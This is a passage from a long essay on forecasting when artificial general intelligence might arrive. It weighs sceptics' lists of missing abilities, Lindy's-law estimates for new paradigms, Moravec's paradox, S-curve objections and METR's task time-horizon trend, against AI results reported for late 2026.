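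Yarrow's main evidence about data efficiency is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that reached the top league of the video game StarCraft II. It first imitated human games and then played against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. AlphaStar needed more than 2,500 times as much practice as a human professional, even on Yarrow's very generous assumption that the professional plays sixteen hours a day from birth to the age of 35, which comes to 23 years of play.

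Better-known sceptics disagree about how much has to change. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers), thinks AGI may come from deep learning but not from large language models. Gary Marcus expects it to come from deep learning combined with something else.

### Testing the premises

Whether AGI needs a missing ability depends partly on how AGI is defined. Yarrow treats fast learning from little data as part of general intelligence, so AGI needs it by definition. If AGI is instead defined by economic tasks, slow learning matters only for tasks where practice is scarce. AlphaStar got 60,000 years of practice in far less time because many copies can play at once and a computer can run a game faster than people play it. But nobody can run psychotherapy sessions that way, and Yarrow points out that privacy makes nearly all recordings of real sessions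 unavailable.

TsviBT takes poor data efficiency as a sign that AI systems lack the methods people use to gain new ideas. He doesn't think it is a barrier in itself, and he wrote in 2025 that it doesn't strongly imply that AGI is far off.

People who claim that present systems lack X often treat a matter of degree as all or nothing. In the dialogue, Demski argued that language models are slightly creative. He cited an experiment in which a model saw only the inputs and outputs of an unnamed function and could sometimes write the function's code. TsviBT replied that the model had merely attached a label to a concept it already had. Demski compared this to a "god of the gaps" argument, since a critic can always define creativity as something just beyond what machines have done so far.

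TsviBT makes the fair complaint that almost any precise test can be passed in a way that misses the point. If he asked for a model that learns from 300 times less data, somebody could train a small model on the internal signals of a large one, claim that it had used very little data, and accuse him of changing the test when he objected. He adds that people often make sound judgments that they couldn't turn into a bet, such as whether a defendant meant to do harm.

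Probably nobody knows how to get most of the abilities on these lists, but inventors don't always need to know in advance. Vladimir Nesov, commenting on TsviBT's essay, observed that when a field has many new parts to work with, experts can find useful combinations by intuition and experiment. Blind search becomes less promising once new parts stop arriving.

Demski gave two recent examples of laboratories getting past a limit. A model that only imitates human writing can't be expected to do much better than that writing. In 2022, OpenAI began to train its chatbot on people's ratings of its answers, which raised the limit to what people can recognise as good. In 2024, it began to train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, which raised the limit to what can be tested. Demski compared this work to whack-a-mole with unlimited retries, and argued that researchers don't need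 a complete theory of intelligence if they can fix one weakness after another.

TsviBT replied that if the number of horses pulling a carriage has doubled from one to two to four to eight, it doesn't follow that a horse-drawn carriage will soon tow a skyscraper. Vehicles did become that powerful, but only after people had made several other inventions. By the end of the dialogue, Demski had lowered his estimate from about 50% to about 30%.

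A long list of missing abilities can also make a technology look further away than it is. If each of Yarrow's six problems has a 50% chance of being solved within ten years, and the solutions are independent, the chance of solving all six is 0.5⁶, or 1.6%. If a single idea would solve all six, the chance is 50%. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, because several of the problems look related. A system that learned quickly from a few examples would also cope better with new situations.

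### Failing at easy things

Some sceptics give more weight to AI systems' failures at things a child can do. A commenter on the dialogue pointed out that Anthropic's model Claude had run a vending machine business worse than a high-school student would, and that language models had trouble finishing the video game Pokémon. The commenter considered these failures a better reason to doubt that AGI was close than anything TsviBT had said about creativity.

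Somebody who can't run a vending machine probably can't prove a hard theorem either, because human abilities tend to go together. The same inference is unreliable for machines, whose abilities don't go together in this way. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it was fairly easy to make a computer play draughts or pass intelligence tests like an adult, but very hard to make it see and move like a one-year-old. This became known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that evolution has had hundreds of millions of years to perfect seeing and moving, so people do both without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning is much newer, and it feels difficult because people are not very good at it.

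How easy a task feels is therefore a poor guide to how much work it would take to automate. Suppose an AI system five years away from AGI would still have an 80% chance of failing at something a child finds easy. Such a failure is then no better evidence than the unreliable advance sign described earlier, which lowered the chance of arrival within five years only from 30% to about 26%. The failure may also have an ordinary cause. Other commenters suggested that the models saw the Pokémon screen badly or had not been trained for anything similar, and solving either problem would not require a new theory of intelligence.

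Such failures show that a system isn't AGI yet, if AGI has to do everything people can. They are stronger evidence that AGI is far away when engineers have worked on the task for years, with plenty of data, and the systems have hardly improved.

Moravec's paradox weakens optimists' arguments just as much. If we can infer little about a machine's other abilities from its failure at an easy task, we can also infer little from its success at a hard one. A person who wins a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad could certainly learn to run a small shop, but a machine that wins the same medal may not be able to.

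### "You need a new paradigm"

Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026) argues that the need for a new paradigm doesn't show that AGI is far away. A paradigm here is a basic technical approach, such as the large language model. Alexander grants for the sake of argument that language models will never become AGI and that somebody must invent a new paradigm first.

Alexander asks how long it should take to find another idea as important as the transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so by Lindy's law the wait for the next idea of this size has an even chance of ending within nine more years and a 25% chance of ending within three, since 3/(9 + 3) is 25%. If AGI needs an advance as big as modern deep learning, which he dates from 2010, the wait has an even chance of ending within sixteen years and a 25% chance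 of ending within about five. He notes that people who think language models are enough for AGI also expect it to take roughly three to five years.

The result depends heavily on how big the missing idea is. Alexander lists six landmarks on the way to present systems, and the same calculation gives very different answers for five of them:

| AGI needs an idea as big as | Years since that idea, in 2026 | Even chance of the next one within | 25% chance within |
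|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks (1950s) | About 70 | 70 years | 23 years |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 59 years | 20 years |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16 years | 5 years |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 9 years | 3 years |
| Step-by-step reasoning (2024) | 2 | 2 years | 8 months |

LeCun thinks deep learning is fine but language models are not, so his view belongs in the transformer row. The view that neural networks themselves are a mistake belongs in the top row. Alexander thinks they are unlikely to be a mistake, because the human brain is a neural network. But we can't tell from the table how fundamental the mistake is, if there is one.

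The calculation also assumes that the next big idea will be the right one. The field could easily produce an idea as important as the transformer that is still not the one needed for AGI. If the next such idea has a one in three chance of being the missing one, the 25% chance within three years falls to about 8%.

Then somebody has to turn the idea into a working system. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT. Alexander replies that companies spent most of that time building larger models, and that the necessary computers now exist. He may be right, but if the next idea also took five years to develop, the date by which AGI has a 25% chance of arriving would move from 2029 to 2034.

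He expects research to get harder as the easy ideas run out, but he thinks growth in the number of researchers will at least make up for this, especially once AI contributes. He therefore calls the Lindy figures an upper limit on the wait. As with other uses of the law, though, the figures are based on a single date and leave out all other evidence. They are good evidence that AGI could need a new paradigm and still arrive in the early 2030s, but weak evidence for the 25%.

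Alexander's second argument doesn't depend on Lindy's law. Companies have little reason to risk money on a new paradigm while larger language models keep getting better. If the models stop improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies try researchers' existing proposals, after which progress will resume where it left off. This assumes that one of those proposals works. In 2023, TsviBT described similar reasoning as an accounting mistake in which people say that no more understanding is needed because somebody else would supply any that was needed.

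### From an obscure paper to AGI in seven years

Even if the right idea already exists in a paper that hardly anyone has read, it might take decades to develop. In an October 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Yarrow called it "extremely unlikely" that a new paradigm could go from conception to a working AGI within seven years.

Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies the brain for clues about future AI, disagreed. He asked readers to imagine hearing a prediction in 2018 about an approach that existed in only a paper or two. The prediction was that within seven years, companies would spend hundreds of billions of dollars on the approach and researchers would write 40,000 papers about it. AI had not yet passed an eighth-grade science test, but this approach would soon pass doctoral exams in every field and solve new problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. All of this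 happened, even though almost anyone in 2018 would have called it extremely unlikely.

Yarrow replied that the example showed only that a lot can happen in seven years. Language models still weren't AGI after those seven years, and even most people who thought they would become AGI expected it to take another two to seven years, for a total of nine to fourteen. Yarrow also gave an example of slower progress. Researchers had the basic method for training deep networks by 1970, but deep learning didn't take off until about forty years later.

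Byrnes pointed out that this supported only the claim that a new paradigm might well take longer than seven years, while Yarrow needed a reason to think it almost certainly would. Byrnes suggested starting at about 50%, because some things in AI take less than seven years and others take more. Yarrow conceded that the original estimate rested on intuition, and added that unusual ideas have trouble getting funding.

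For much of its forty years, deep learning was held back by slow computers and small datasets, while the transformer arrived after both had improved. A new idea that can use the same chips and software might develop as fast as the transformer did, or faster. Another forum member objected that engineers had tuned those tools for the present paradigm and that a different one would have its own bottlenecks. These two examples are too few to support a figure as precise as 50%, let alone "extremely unlikely".

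Yarrow's forecast has the same weakness. *AI won’t achieve general intelligence through scaling* mostly argues that bigger versions of present systems won't become AGI. But a probability below 0.1% has to cover every route to AGI, including an idea that nobody has had yet, and Yarrow says that nobody can predict when such ideas will come. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the missing idea turns up by 2029, and then a 10% chance that somebody turns it into AGI by 2032. The chance of AGI by this route alone is then 0.2%, twice Yarrow's upper limit.

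Byrnes thinks that language models will never become AGI, but he doesn't infer that AGI is far away. He expects a new, more brain-like paradigm, and guesses that it will take 5 to 25 years. The cortex, the brain's outer layer, has a fairly uniform structure, and the human genome is too small to contain a very long design. He concludes that there is probably a fairly simple learning method that nobody has found yet. Once researchers get it to do anything impressive, he expects superintelligence within two years, using far less computing power than language models do. In July 2026 he added that language models went through a long series of improvements mostly because they depend on data and computing power, so a brain-like system wouldn't need to do the same.

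Much of this is speculative. Neuroscientists have studied the cortex for a long time without finding the method, and several of Byrnes's readers doubted that it is simple. One of them also argued that people expect AGI soon only because language models have succeeded. If those models are a dead end, this reader said, forecasts should return to what they were before.

Yarrow agrees with that criticism, and it is a good one. Someone who expects AGI soon because of recent progress can't keep the same forecast after deciding that the progress was in the wrong direction. But they needn't return all the way to the forecast they held before that progress. Another reader estimated that about $200,000 now buys roughly as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime, and that the price would fall to about $30,000 within five years. Many more people can therefore afford to test new ideas at that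 scale. The reader didn't think this alone could justify more than about a 25% chance of AGI within ten years.

### Going round an obstacle

The engineer Eric Drexler gives a different reason to distrust lists of missing abilities. *The Bypass Principle* argues that people overrate obstacles because they can see the obstacles but not yet the ways around them. For example, scientists had long struggled to design new protein molecules before AI gave them a method that avoided much of the difficulty.

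Most of Drexler's examples concern how AI spreads through the economy. A company that wants to automate programming can divide the job into parts, automate the ones it can, and give the rest to people. It doesn't have to wait for a machine that can do everything a programmer does. If a factory is too rigid to change, a new competitor can replace it. Drexler calculates that automating 90% of a production process could multiply what each worker produces by ten, so it is a mistake to focus on the remaining 10%.

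This is a strong reply to the claim that AI can't transform the economy until it has X, but a weaker one to the claim that AGI is far away, because a system that does only 90% of human intellectual work isn't AGI under most definitions. Also, the principle is only that people *often* find a way round obstacles, which doesn't help anyone tell in advance which ones they can't avoid.

It bears on AGI mainly through research. Nick Tarleton, another commenter on TsviBT's essay, thought it would be bizarre for the missing ideas to take several decades when AI is already valuable enough to attract enormous effort and may soon speed up the research. TsviBT answered with the example of a computer program that spends 50% of its time on one job and 25% on each of two others. Cutting the first job from 50% to 1% of the original running time makes the program almost twice as fast. Cutting it further,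 to 0.1%, makes almost no difference, because the other two jobs still take just as long.

Drexler and TsviBT are using the same arithmetic. If AI can do a fraction *a* of the work in no time at all, and can't help with the rest, then:

*largest possible speed-up* = 1/(1 − *a*)

When *a* is 50%, research can go at most twice as fast, and when *a* is 90%, ten times as fast. A forty-year wait could shrink to twenty years or to four, respectively. The disagreement is therefore about how much of the work of inventing AGI consists of having the rare, deep ideas that TsviBT thinks machines can't have. In the dialogue, he said that most researchers never have one.

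### What AI had done by late 2026

Several of these writers named things AI could not do, and some of their claims can now be checked. In 2025, Demski complained in *Do confident short timelines make sense?* that when he asked a language model to prove a new theorem, the proof usually contained a basic logical error. He added that newer models made the same errors, but the errors were harder to spot. Yarrow wrote in November of that year that trillions of words of output had not included one correct and novel idea in any academic field, and that even a millionfold increase in data and computing power might not change this.

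A year later, AI systems were solving some of the most famous problems in mathematics. In November 2026, a proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Byrnes had used the hypothesis the year before as his example of a problem that stays open despite a million-dollar prize.

Scott Aaronson reported on his blog that on 23 November Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a question open since the late 1970s. The question concerns the determinant and the permanent, two ways of turning a square table of numbers into a single number. Both multiply one entry from each row and column, in every possible combination. The determinant adds some of these products and subtracts others, and it can be calculated quickly. The permanent adds them all, and the proofs establish that no method using only additions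 and multiplications can calculate it quickly for large tables. Both proofs come with versions that a computer can check line by line.

These results refute the claim that language models and their successors can't produce a correct and novel idea, and it did not take a millionfold increase in scale. Yarrow had also said in a forum discussion that a model would count as having a novel idea if it read the mathematical literature and came up with new proofs. The other tests have fared less clearly:

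| What AI could not do | Who named it | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tell valid proofs from invalid ones in general | TsviBT, 2023 | Met |
| Produce one correct and novel idea in any academic field | Yarrow, 2025 | Met |
| Complete realistic software tasks that take a person 8 to 16 hours | A commenter on the dialogue, 2025 | Met for tasks with checkable answers |
| Invent many mathematical concepts as interesting as those of human mathematicians | TsviBT, 2025 | Not shown |
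| Match the language models of early 2025 with 300 times less training data | TsviBT, 2025 | Not shown |
| Do insightful science on its own | TsviBT, 2025 | Too vague to judge |
| Understand things deeply | TsviBT, 2023 | Too vague to judge |

The commenter who named the software test said that passing it would change their mind about how soon AGI might come. In November 2026 the evaluation organisation METR reported time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, well above the upper limit of 16 hours. But METR measured these horizons on tasks with checkable answers, and the commenter had in mind messier work, in which a programmer has to go back and ask the customer what they want.

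Proving a famous conjecture is also different from inventing concepts. People had already stated the Riemann hypothesis and VP ≠ VNP and decided that they mattered. TsviBT asked for many concepts that mathematicians would find as interesting as their own, and it can take them years to learn which new concepts are worth keeping. Still, proofs this difficult make it harder to believe that AI is nowhere near passing the test.

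On data efficiency, the best evidence in the dialogue was the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on about as much text as a person meets while growing up. The entrants roughly matched GPT-2, a model from 2019. Demski was impressed, since he had expected even that to be impossible, and he thought a better-funded attempt might reach the level of GPT-4. TsviBT considered the result much worse than current models. He later said he should have asked for a 1,000-fold or 3,000-fold reduction in training data instead of a 300-fold one, because he wanted a model that learns from at most ten times as many books as a well-read person has read by forty.

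The word "insightful" leaves too much room for argument. Someone could say the proof of VP ≠ VNP already passes the science test because theoretical computer science is a science, while someone else could insist on a discovery about the physical world, on a question the machine chose itself. TsviBT had the same problem with a more detailed test. In 2023 he proposed removing every mention of angular momentum, a measure of rotation used in physics, from a model's training data and seeing whether the model could learn to reason about it. Two years later he called the example confused because he could no longer say which related ideas the experimenters should also remove.

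A sceptic could still apply TsviBT's own lesson and conclude that proving the Riemann hypothesis takes less general intelligence than people thought. That may be partly true. Mathematics suits present methods unusually well, because a computer can check proofs and so give a model endless reliable practice. On Demski's account of what limits these systems, one would expect them to succeed at mathematics before psychotherapy or business negotiations. But each time a sceptic gives this answer, the claim that AGI needs X gets weaker. If a machine without X can prove the Riemann hypothesis, fewer kinds of intellectual work could require X.

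## Arguing from the gap that remains and the speed of progress

Naming a missing ability does not give a date. A forecaster who wants one has to estimate how much work remains and how fast it is going:

*remaining time* = *remaining gap* ÷ *speed of progress*

A crew that has 40 kilometres of road left to pave, and paves 2 kilometres a week, will finish in 20 weeks. A sceptic who says that a technology has a long way to go and is moving slowly is making this calculation, and so is an enthusiast who says that it is moving fast and will soon arrive. Both of them need what the road crew has:

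- A measure that tracks the goal. Every kilometre of new surface brings the crew a kilometre closer to a finished road.
- A known end point. The crew has a map that shows where the road stops.
- A predictable speed. The crew will probably pave about as much next week as it did this week.

The speed of progress can matter far more than the gap that remains. Suppose a project has covered 1% of the distance to its goal after ten years. If it keeps moving at a steady speed, the other 99% will take 990 years, but if the distance covered keeps doubling every year, the project will finish in less than seven years.

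| Years from now | Steady speed | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 8% |
| 5 | 1.5% | 32% |
| 6 | 1.6% | 64% |
| 7 | 1.7% | Finished |

"Only 1% after ten years" is true in both columns. To tell them apart, a forecaster needs to know how much of the project was done a year ago. The figure was 0.9% at a steady speed and 0.5% with doubling. A mistake about the gap also affects the two forecasts very differently. If the project has really covered only 0.5%, the steady forecast grows by a thousand years and the doubling forecast by one year.

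### Asking experts how far they have come

The economist Robin Hanson, who was an AI researcher from 1985 to 1993, applied this method to AI in *AI Progress Estimate* in 2012. He asked people with about twenty years' experience how far their part of the field had moved towards human-level ability in that time, and whether progress was speeding up. For his own area, reasoning with probabilities, he guessed 5–10% with no noticeable acceleration, and others at the conference he was attending roughly agreed. At that rate, the rest would take between 180 and 380 years. Hanson concluded that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps a great many centuries.

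He went on collecting answers until 2017. The last column below extends some of them in a straight line:

| Expert and year | Field | Progress in twenty years | Further years at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | Reasoning by analogy | 5% | 380 |
| Murray Shanahan, 2012 | Representing knowledge | 10% | 180 |
| Claire Cardie, 2013 | Processing language | 20% | 80 |
| Boi Faltings, 2013 | Solving constraint problems | Already past human level | 0 |
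| Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Grasping objects with robots | Under 1% | Over 1,980 |
| Henry Kautz, 2016 | Processing language | 10% | 180 |
| Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Explanations that people can understand | Under 0.5% | Over 3,980 |

Other surveys gave very different results. In *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* (2015), Katja Grace noted that experts asked directly when human-level AI would arrive tended to say in thirty or forty years. She suggested that Hanson's small sample might have happened to draw on slow fields or on researchers who were hard to impress. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* extrapolated 372 years to human-level AI from Hanson's answers, but only 36 from a larger survey the group ran in 2016. In that survey, 67% of respondents thought progress was accelerating, compared with 44% of Hanson's.

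Acceleration can shorten the wait a lot. Suppose a field covered the first 10% of the distance in the last twenty years, and its speed doubles every twenty years from now on. It will cover another 20% in the next twenty years, 40% in the twenty after that, and the last 30% in seven or eight more. The wait is about 48 years, compared with 180 at a constant speed.

The forecasts for language now look much too late. A straight line through Cardie's answer reaches human level in 2093, and one through Kautz's reaches it in 2196, but by 2025 a language model could pass for human in Turing's imitation game. Human-level skill with language covers more than that test, but the difference is hardly enough to explain a gap of seventy years. A straight line also leaves out the acceleration in language progress that Kautz had noticed.

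The meaning of "5% of the way" is also unclear. Gregory Lewis argues in *General capability* (2026) that nobody has a proper scale for AI ability. One more point on an AI test could reflect a large gain in ability or almost none, whereas one degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the thermometer. Test scores can therefore show that one model is better than another, but not how much better.

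If Lewis is right, neither the fraction of the distance covered nor the speed is a well-defined number. Forecasting is still possible in some cases. A cook using a thermometer whose degrees are unevenly spaced can predict when water will boil if the reading rises in a regular way and the boiling point is marked on the glass. Nobody has marked the point on a scale of AI progress that corresponds to AGI.

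### The first-step fallacy

Optimists often count every success as progress towards the final goal. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the "first-step fallacy", borrowing the term from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher on machine translation. *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021) quotes Dreyfus's description of the belief that researchers had been "inching along a continuum" that ends in AI. On that view, even a trivial improvement to a program is a step forward. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared this to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards the Moon.

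A monkey climbing a tree to reach the Moon does get higher, but climbing only works up to the top of the tree, and after that the monkey needs a completely different method. A graph of its height would rise even though it was no closer to being able to reach the Moon. Bernstein's graph of landing heights misleads in the opposite direction, because it stayed flat while engineers were getting closer to a Moon landing.

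Mitchell notes that people described the chess computer Deep Blue, IBM's question-answering system Watson, and OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as steps towards something much bigger. She also warns that the names of tests can mislead. By 2021, machines had beaten people on tests with names like "reading comprehension", and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. But the tests covered only a narrow version of the skill, and on many of them a machine could find the right answer through statistical patterns without being able to read in the ordinary sense. A forecaster who used those scores to measure the gap between machines and human readers would have wrongly concluded that it had closed.

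Mitchell expected the cycle of excitement and disappointment in AI to continue. Her examples included Deep Blue, whose methods turned out to be of little use outside chess, but also GPT-3, whose successors use the same basic design and now write software and prove theorems. So "a step toward general intelligence" looks like a reasonable description of GPT-3, although that is much easier to see in 2026 than in 2021. One clue in 2021 was that GPT-3 could at least attempt almost any task that someone could put into words, while Deep Blue could only play chess.

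The fallacy is therefore to assume that a success counts towards the goal without asking whether the same method will work on what remains. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) says that narrow and general intelligence may differ in important ways, so advances in one may not apply to the other. That is a good reply to someone who infers from a chess victory that AGI is near, but it gives no reason to think that AGI is far away.

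### When the finish line moves

Even real progress can leave the remaining gap almost as large as before. In *The AI Progress Paradox* (Second Thoughts, 2023), the software engineer Steve Newman argues that people discover the full size of some problems only as they solve parts of them. A driverless car has to stay in its lane before it can travel far enough to encounter blowing rubbish, and cope with rubbish before it can travel far enough to encounter many fire engines. One car drove into a construction site and got stuck in wet concrete. People also disabled cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and Newman knew of nobody who had predicted this.

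In 2023, sixteen years after a promising contest in 2007, Newman still judged self-driving cars "not ready for prime time", although companies had by then driven millions of miles with nobody at the wheel. He sees the same pattern in cancer research, where scientists learned along the way that cancer is many diseases.

Suppose a team knows of 100 problems and solves ten a month. It expects to finish in ten months. But if every ten solutions reveal five new problems, there are really 200 problems to solve, and the work takes twenty months. In general, if each solution reveals *r* new problems on average, and *r* is less than 1, then:

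*total number of problems* = *number known at the start* ÷ (1 − *r*)

When *r* is 0.8, the total is 500 and the work takes fifty months. When *r* is 1 or more, the team never finishes. The team solves ten problems a month in every case, so we can't predict the delay from its speed, but we can from the length of the list. With *r* at 0.8, the team has solved 100 problems after ten months and still has 80 left.

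The last part of a job can also take most of the time because it is harder. Suppose engineers need two years to build a car that handles 90% of situations, and two more years each time they cut the remaining failures by a factor of ten. The car handles 99% after four years, 99.9% after six, and 99.9999% only after twelve. Someone who extrapolated in a straight line from the first two years would have expected the engineers to finish within another three months. Programmers see a milder version of this when a project repeatedly seems to be one bug away from working.

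The remaining gap can turn out to be smaller than people thought. Newman points out that machines often do a particular job without the general intelligence people assumed it needed, as happened with chess and with GPT-4's high marks in a school biology exam. He therefore expected machines to become able to do some individual tasks unexpectedly early, even though he thought AGI was probably decades away.

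He noticed that the successes of 2023 had two things in common. The tasks needed no background knowledge of a particular workplace, and a qualified person could do each part in a few minutes without going back to revise. In *AI is Racing Forward* (Second Thoughts, late 2024), he compared AI to a speedboat crossing the Pacific, because it was moving very fast but had a very long way to go. His examples of what AI could not yet do included writing a tightly plotted novel and sorting out a struggling team. One reader replied that some of his examples showed only that nobody had given the AI the relevant emails and records.

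The limit of a few minutes no longer applies, at least for software. The lack of background knowledge has been harder to fix, and many AI tests still avoid the problem by using tasks that don't require such knowledge.

### "Every exponential flattens"

When an optimist shows a curve that is rising exponentially, a common reply is that all such curves eventually become S-curves. An S-curve, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential, then slows down and levels off at a ceiling. The number of people who have caught a new disease follows one, because the disease eventually runs out of people to infect. The usual formula is:

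*y* = *C*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *C* is the ceiling, *r* is the early growth rate and *m* is the inflection point, the moment when growth starts to slow. At that point *y* is half of *C*.

Nothing can grow forever, so the reply is true. Gregory Lewis calculated in a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum that 1,000 people whose number grew by 0.9% a year would be about as numerous as the atoms in the observable universe after 20,000 years. But the reply is useful to a forecaster only if it says where the ceiling is, and early data can't show that. Long before the inflection point, the formula is almost the same as:

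*y* ≈ *C*e^(−*rm*) × e^(*rt*)

The early data reveal *r* and the product *C*e^(−*rm*), but a low ceiling with an early inflection point can give the same product as a high ceiling with a late one. In this example, both curves start at 1 and at first almost double every year:

| Year | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 13.9 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 39 | 64 |
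| 10 | 91 | 929 |

After four years the curves differ by about 15%. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI models can complete, estimates that the usual error in its figures is about a factor of two in either direction. With errors that large, a single measurement could not reliably tell these curves apart even in year 6, just before the lower one reaches its inflection point.

#### Calling the top too early

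In a post on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander collected some failed predictions that a trend was about to level off. The United Nations repeatedly predicted this for falling birth rates, which kept falling at the same pace. The World Energy Outlook, a regular set of energy forecasts, made the same mistake about the growth of solar power. Alexander picked these cases because they were embarrassing, so they don't show how often such predictions fail. He also gives an example of a trend that did level off, the airspeed record, which rose through several generations of engine and then stopped at about 3,500 km/h because nobody wanted to pay for the next generation.

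His favourite failure is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which fitted an S-curve to METR's time horizons for 15 leading models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes half the time. The paper found that the curve's inflection point had already passed, on 6 June 2025. The best models around that date had horizons of between 94 and 138 minutes. The curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, so the ceiling should have been roughly three to five hours. Eleven days after the paper's date of 9 February 2026, METR added Claude Opus 4.6 to its chart, with a horizon of about 12 hours.

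Alexander describes the curve as a prediction, which is a little unfair. Ge and her colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania wrote that they were not offering a rigorous forecast and that continued exponential growth was plausible. They wanted to show that the data did not rule out a plateau, and they were right. Their curve fit the past much better, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But they acknowledged that the comparison was not fair, because METR had fitted the logarithms of the horizons, while they had fitted the horizons themselves and measured the error on those too.

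Ge and colleagues also expected a slowdown for a reason that did not depend on the shape of the curve. They treated a model's ability as the product of two technologies, the basic language model and the newer training in step-by-step reasoning, each with its own S-curve. The first began to level off in late 2024, just as the second was starting to rise quickly, so together they looked like one exponential. They estimated that reasoning would reach its inflection point in June 2026, after which the trend would need another breakthrough to continue.

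#### Do new curves arrive in time?

On the Effective Altruism Forum, a member called Lizka argued that progress on the thing people care about usually continues roughly as a naive forecast would predict. Sceptics are often right that a particular source of progress will run out, but then something unexpected replaces it. As Drexler also argued, obstacles are easier to see than the ways around them.

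Another member, titotal, asked why each new development should turn up at exactly the right moment. A series of S-curves could have long flat stretches between them, and AI has had long "winters" when money and interest dried up. Somebody replied that those winters are hard to see on a graph of computer chess performance. Lizka then explained that the claim was only that forecasters should give some weight to the trend continuing, because their account of what drives it is usually incomplete.

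Another respondent asked which trends this rule had worked for. It would have misled anyone forecasting Spain's economy in 2009. It also fits world population poorly, since population has for decades grown linearly rather than exponentially, by about a billion people every twelve years.

Lewis thought it safe to say that a trend will flatten at some point, but extremely hard to predict when. With no other information, he leaned slightly towards "soon". Alexander's default is Lindy's law, which predicts that a trend will continue for about as long as it already has. Both would prefer to know the mechanism behind the trend. An epidemiologist who knows how many people can still catch a disease doesn't have to guess from the curve where cases will level off. For AI, forecasters can estimate how many data centres companies will build, but they don't know how long researchers will keep finding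 new training methods. The objection that progress will flatten is therefore weak until somebody identifies what is about to run out.

### METR's time horizons

METR's chart is the best-known attempt to measure the speed of AI progress. To make it, METR gives the same tasks to skilled people and to AI models, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It times the people, and then fits a curve to each model's results. If *t* is how long a task takes a person, *h* is the model's time horizon and *β* is how quickly longer tasks get harder for it, then:

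*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

When a task's length *t* equals the model's horizon *h*, the chance of success is 50%. A model with a 27-hour horizon therefore succeeds half the time on 27-hour tasks and, if *β* is 1, 80% of the time on tasks of just under seven hours.

The horizon measures task difficulty, and the model usually works several times faster than a person. The 50% success rate describes tasks of that length as a group, and the model's chance of success varies from one task to another. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

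This measure answers part of Lewis's complaint, because an hour of human work means something outside the test. But multiplying a task's length by the same factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models. They found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were all about equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the early growth was therefore less impressive than it looked. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially.

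Long tasks are also difficult to time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) found that a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but that no version of the analysis changed the doubling time by as much as 10%. It did not test the possibility that METR used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

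#### From 27 hours to a work year

In November 2026, METR reported a 27-hour horizon on a new, harder set of tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, which is 74 times as long as 27 hours, or 6.2 doublings. At the current speed, the horizon would reach a work year in about 22 months, in the autumn of 2028.

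The answer depends on which stretch of the past supplies the speed. METR's January update gave different doubling times for different periods:

| Trend | Doubling time | Time from 27 to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 40 months |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 27 months |
| November 2026 report | 3.6 months | 22 months |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 18 months |

An error in the starting point matters less. If the true horizon is 2.3 times shorter than METR estimates, the date moves by only about four months.

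The speed must first hold for another six doublings if the calculation is to tell us anything about AGI. Short-range forecasts from the trend have been fairly accurate. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, a forecaster recalls predicting a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 and then doubting that figure when Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours within weeks. The original prediction now looks good, although METR has changed the tasks. *METR Time Horizons*, written early in the year, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year and expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies could no longer increase spending on reasoning training so quickly. A doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year, so the slowdown had not appeared by November.

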